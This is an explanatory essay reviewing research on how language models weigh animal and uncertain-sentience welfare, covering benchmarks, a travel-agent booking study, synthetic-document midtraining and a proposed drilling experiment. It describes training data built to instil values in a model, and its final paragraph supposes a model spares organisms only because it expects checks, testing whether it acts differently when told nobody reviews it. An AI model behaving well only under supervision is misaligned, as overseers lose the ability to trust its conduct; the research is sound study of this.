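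Inspect Evals' *MORU* describes a related test of moral reasoning under uncertainty, with 67 questions, each in three languages. In about half of them, the user is a researcher who has found organisms in the ocean of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, and nobody knows whether they feel anything. In one scenario, the chief geologist wants to collect 50% more water by drilling faster, which would probably kill any organisms near the drill. Other questions are about shutting down thousands of virtual agents.

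In February 2026, overall scores ranged from 0.71 for Grok 4.1 Fast to 0.84 for GPT-5.2. The five models scored between 0.70 and 0.89 for acknowledging uncertainty, but only between 0.36 and 0.59 for taking precautions with unfamiliar beings. *MORU a benchmark for generalized moral compassion* reports the same weakness in all ten models compared.

These questions test the hopeful argument more closely than questions about pigs do, because they involve real doubt about sentience and sometimes a stated trade-off. But the model itself loses nothing by recommending slower drilling.

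### Whom models rank higher

In 2022, *Speciesist bias in AI* found that the texts used to train language models contain patterns that deny animals mental abilities. It criticized developers for neglecting this bias while they worked on sexism and racism.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested the models themselves for such bias in three ways. They first gave 17 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, 1,003 statements, one of which praised a pigskin jacket. On average, the models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist but called only 34% morally wrong. The models condemned using animals for fur more often (49%) than for meat (28%), much as Western societies do. Like the pork-eaters who accepted that pigs are clever, the models often recognised a fact without making the moral judgement one might expect.

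The researchers then gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had used with people. When one boat carried a human and another carried dogs or pigs, the models nearly always chose to save the human, even when the choice was between one human and 100 animals. Adults chose the human less consistently, and children much less consistently.

The models responded differently when the researchers told them how intelligent each individual was. They had to choose whether to treat a human or a chimpanzee with the same capacity to suffer, when there was only enough medicine for one. When the two were equally intelligent, all seven models were neutral. When the chimpanzee was more intelligent, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two stayed neutral. People favoured the human in every case.

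The models may have been ranking the two by cognitive ability. The researchers offer this explanation only tentatively, because mentioning intelligence may have made the models consider it. A superintelligence that ranked beings this way would place humans below itself.

In the third test, four models had to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They complied with 59% of the prompts about pigs, cows and chickens, and refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins. All three tests recorded only what models wrote, and newer models may respond differently from these four, which date from 2023 and 2024.

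### What a travel agent books

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested what models did as travel agents with tools for searching and booking. The results dated July 2026 cover ten models. For example, a user might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals. The agent could book a bullfight, which fitted the request best, or something like a flamenco show. There were 13 such scenarios, and the researchers varied prices, ratings and the order of the options.

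Claude Opus 4.8 avoided harmful options 64.7% of the time, about as often as an agent choosing at random would have (65%). The other nine models avoided them between 19% and 40% of the time, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lowest, though a summary in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?* (Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the range for those nine as 18% to 47%. The paper says that these models can describe what is wrong with bullfighting when asked directly.

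The models' low scores don't prove that they are indifferent to animals. The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so a model that only tried to fulfill the request would score badly. Nobody has yet measured what human travel agents would book. But the test does measure whether a model will spare the animals when that means giving the user a slightly worse match, and most models usually didn't.

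Differences between the scenarios are more informative. On average, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1%. Doubt about the animals' sentience can hardly explain this gap. The models were more likely to avoid an activity if a larger share of public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58 across the 13 scenarios). They may have learned from human texts which kinds of cruelty people object to, though the researchers couldn't inspect the training data.

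In a second version, the agent worked for a travel company that said it favoured experiences that were good for people, animals and places. The models then avoided harmful options 48 percentage points more often on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 94% of the time. A sentence or two from an employer affected the models' choices far more than any concern they already had. They may have been following instructions, in which case an employer with the opposite values could change their choices just as easily.

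All the animals in the test were mammals or birds, whose sentience is widely accepted, so the test doesn't show how models treat beings whose sentience is in doubt.

### The rules developers publish

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. The constitution contains a long, unranked list of things for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm, including the welfare of non-human beings that matter morally. In it, Anthropic also asks Claude to treat moral questions as open and to remain appropriately uncertain between ethical theories. Anthropic is therefore trying to produce the moral uncertainty from which the hopeful argument begins, but the constitution doesn't specify how much of a user's request Claude should give up for an animal that might be sentient.

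The 2025 editions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* have no section on animals. They mainly cover whose instructions a model should follow and what serious harms it should avoid. Under them, a model should generally describe the main views on disputed moral questions fairly, without pursuing its own agenda.

Both companies discourage models from moralising when nobody has asked. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but it conflicts with one of ANIMA's criteria, which rewards a model for pointing out harm to animals that the user hasn't mentioned. An agent with booking tools could avoid the conflict by choosing the flamenco show without comment.

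Regulators have asked for little so far. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists risk to non-human welfare among the risks developers should consider, according to Brazilek and colleagues, but requires no particular test.

### Training a model to care

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, first released as a preprint in March 2026, tried to change a model's values by training it on additional documents. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to generate roughly 2,500 documents that resembled research reports and policy papers. The documents described organisations that considered animal welfare and got better results, such as greater efficiency or more innovation, but never stated that anyone ought to care about animals. Many also included the claim that helpful, honest AIs naturally develop empathy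 for non-human beings.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on these documents. For comparison, they trained another copy on questions about animals paired with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary training unrelated to animals, to see whether the effect would last. The table gives their scores on the original 26 questions.

| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
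|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of training on documents had almost disappeared after 5,000 examples, and commercial developers use far more. The comparison between the two methods was also unfair, because the document method used about 27 times as much relevant text. Linking compassion to the model's identity as an AI assistant made the effect stronger.

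Most encouragingly, the model trained on the documents showed more compassion towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned, than a model trained on documents about urban density. This comparison used a separate set of 15 questions, and the difference persisted after some ordinary training. If this held for much larger systems, teaching an AI to care about animals might help protect people too. In their online summary, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) say the gap on these questions was 11 percentage points, but the paper gives that figure for the animal benchmark. They acknowledge that they tested only one small model and that nobody has checked the judge model's marks against those of human experts.

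The documents never required a choice between kindness and success. In the restraint condition, they taught the model that caring for animals also makes an organisation more efficient, so c is zero or less. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model would do if it learned that sparing animals makes an organisation less successful. It also measured only the model's answers, though the effect might extend to actions. Brazilek and colleagues cite a May 2026 Anthropic study in which training on synthetic documents improved models' behaviour both in conversation and in tasks with tools.

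### The Shepherd Test

The Shepherd Test, which Bouneffouf and colleagues at IBM proposed in 2025, would at least measure what an AI does to weaker agents. Their household robot shares a home with a cleaning robot, a toy that keeps malfunctioning and a simulated pet that needs charging. The robot earns rewards only for keeping the house running well, so helping the others can cost it something. An observer gives it four scores between 0 and 1:

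| Score | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | How far it uses weaker agents for its own goals | Placing the toy so that it blocks sunlight |
| Control | How far it determines what they do | Keeping the pet out of some rooms |
| Care | Help that brings it no direct benefit | Freeing the cleaning robot when it is stuck |
| Self-preservation | How much priority it gives to its own survival | Refusing to help when its battery is low |

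To pass, the robot must reach a minimum on all four. The minimums for use, control and self-preservation are well above 0.5, while the one for care lies between two unspecified bounds. Suppose the first three minimums are 0.8 and the minimum for care is 0.2. A robot with 0.9 for use, control and self-preservation and 0.3 for care passes. A robot with 0.9 for care and 0.1 for use fails because it exploits the others less than the test requires.

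A pass therefore isn't evidence of good treatment. None of the four scores measures the moral justification that the researchers also ask for, and they have not reported testing any model. The scores could still be useful if someone dropped the pass mark and recorded how care changes as helping requires more sacrifice.

### An experiment that varies doubt and cost

None of these tests varies both how likely a being is to be sentient and what it costs to spare it.

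| Test | What it records | Is sentience in doubt? | What care costs the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMA | Answers | In some questions | Nothing |
| MORU | Answers | In many questions | Nothing, though some scenarios describe a cost |
| Speciesism study | Answers | Rarely | Nothing |
| Travel agent | Bookings | No | A slightly worse match to the request |
| Shepherd Test | Actions, if anyone runs it | The paper doesn't say | Some household performance |

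An experiment could adapt the Europa scenario. An AI agent runs a simulated drilling site and earns points for the water it collects. Before each job, the agent reads a report giving the chance that organisms under the drill can suffer. It can drill there or move the drill and lose some points. The experimenters vary the stated chance and the number of points lost by moving, and for each chance they find the most points the agent will give up to move the drill.

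An agent that follows the condition p × h > c will give up at most p × h points. If its limit is 4 points when the chance p is 0.1, it is acting as though h were 40, and its limit should rise to 20 points when p is 0.5. An agent that cares only about cost has the same limit regardless of the report.

| Stated chance of sentience | Limit for an agent that weighs doubt (h = 40) | Limit for an agent that considers only cost | Limit for an indifferent agent |
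|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 0.9 | 36 points | 4 points | 0 |

The experimenters would also need a version without a moral question, because language models are often poor at this kind of decision. *CATWAY* (2026), a paper on robots, cites studies in which telling models how bad errors would be hardly changed their decisions, or didn't change them enough. In this version, the report could give the chance that a cable lies under the drill, and hitting it would lose 40 points. If a model responds correctly to the cable but ignores the organisms, it can do the calculation but gives the organisms little weight. If it fails with both, it may just be bad at using probabilities.

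*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a similar design for ordinary decisions. In one example, an event has a 0.3 chance of happening. Acting leads to a loss of 20 if it doesn't happen, and holding back leads to a loss of 80 if it does. The expected loss is 0.7 × 20 = 14 for acting and 0.3 × 80 = 24 for holding back, so the model should act. No published study seems to have applied this design to beings whose sentience is uncertain.

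Other versions could separate the two kinds of doubt. The report might state that the organisms certainly suffer but that ethicists disagree about whether their suffering matters, and instead give a probability that it matters. The experimenters could also ask the model beforehand how many points it would give up, then compare its answer with what it does.

Giving the model something real to lose is harder, because it may not care how much water a simulated company collects. First training it to earn points would give it something closer to a stake, though the training might also teach it to ignore everything else. People can also retrain or switch off present models, so a model might spare the organisms because it expects someone to check. The experimenters could tell it in some trials that nobody will review its decisions. If it then no longer moved the drill to spare the organisms, its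 earlier restraint probably depended on supervision, which a dominant agent would not have.
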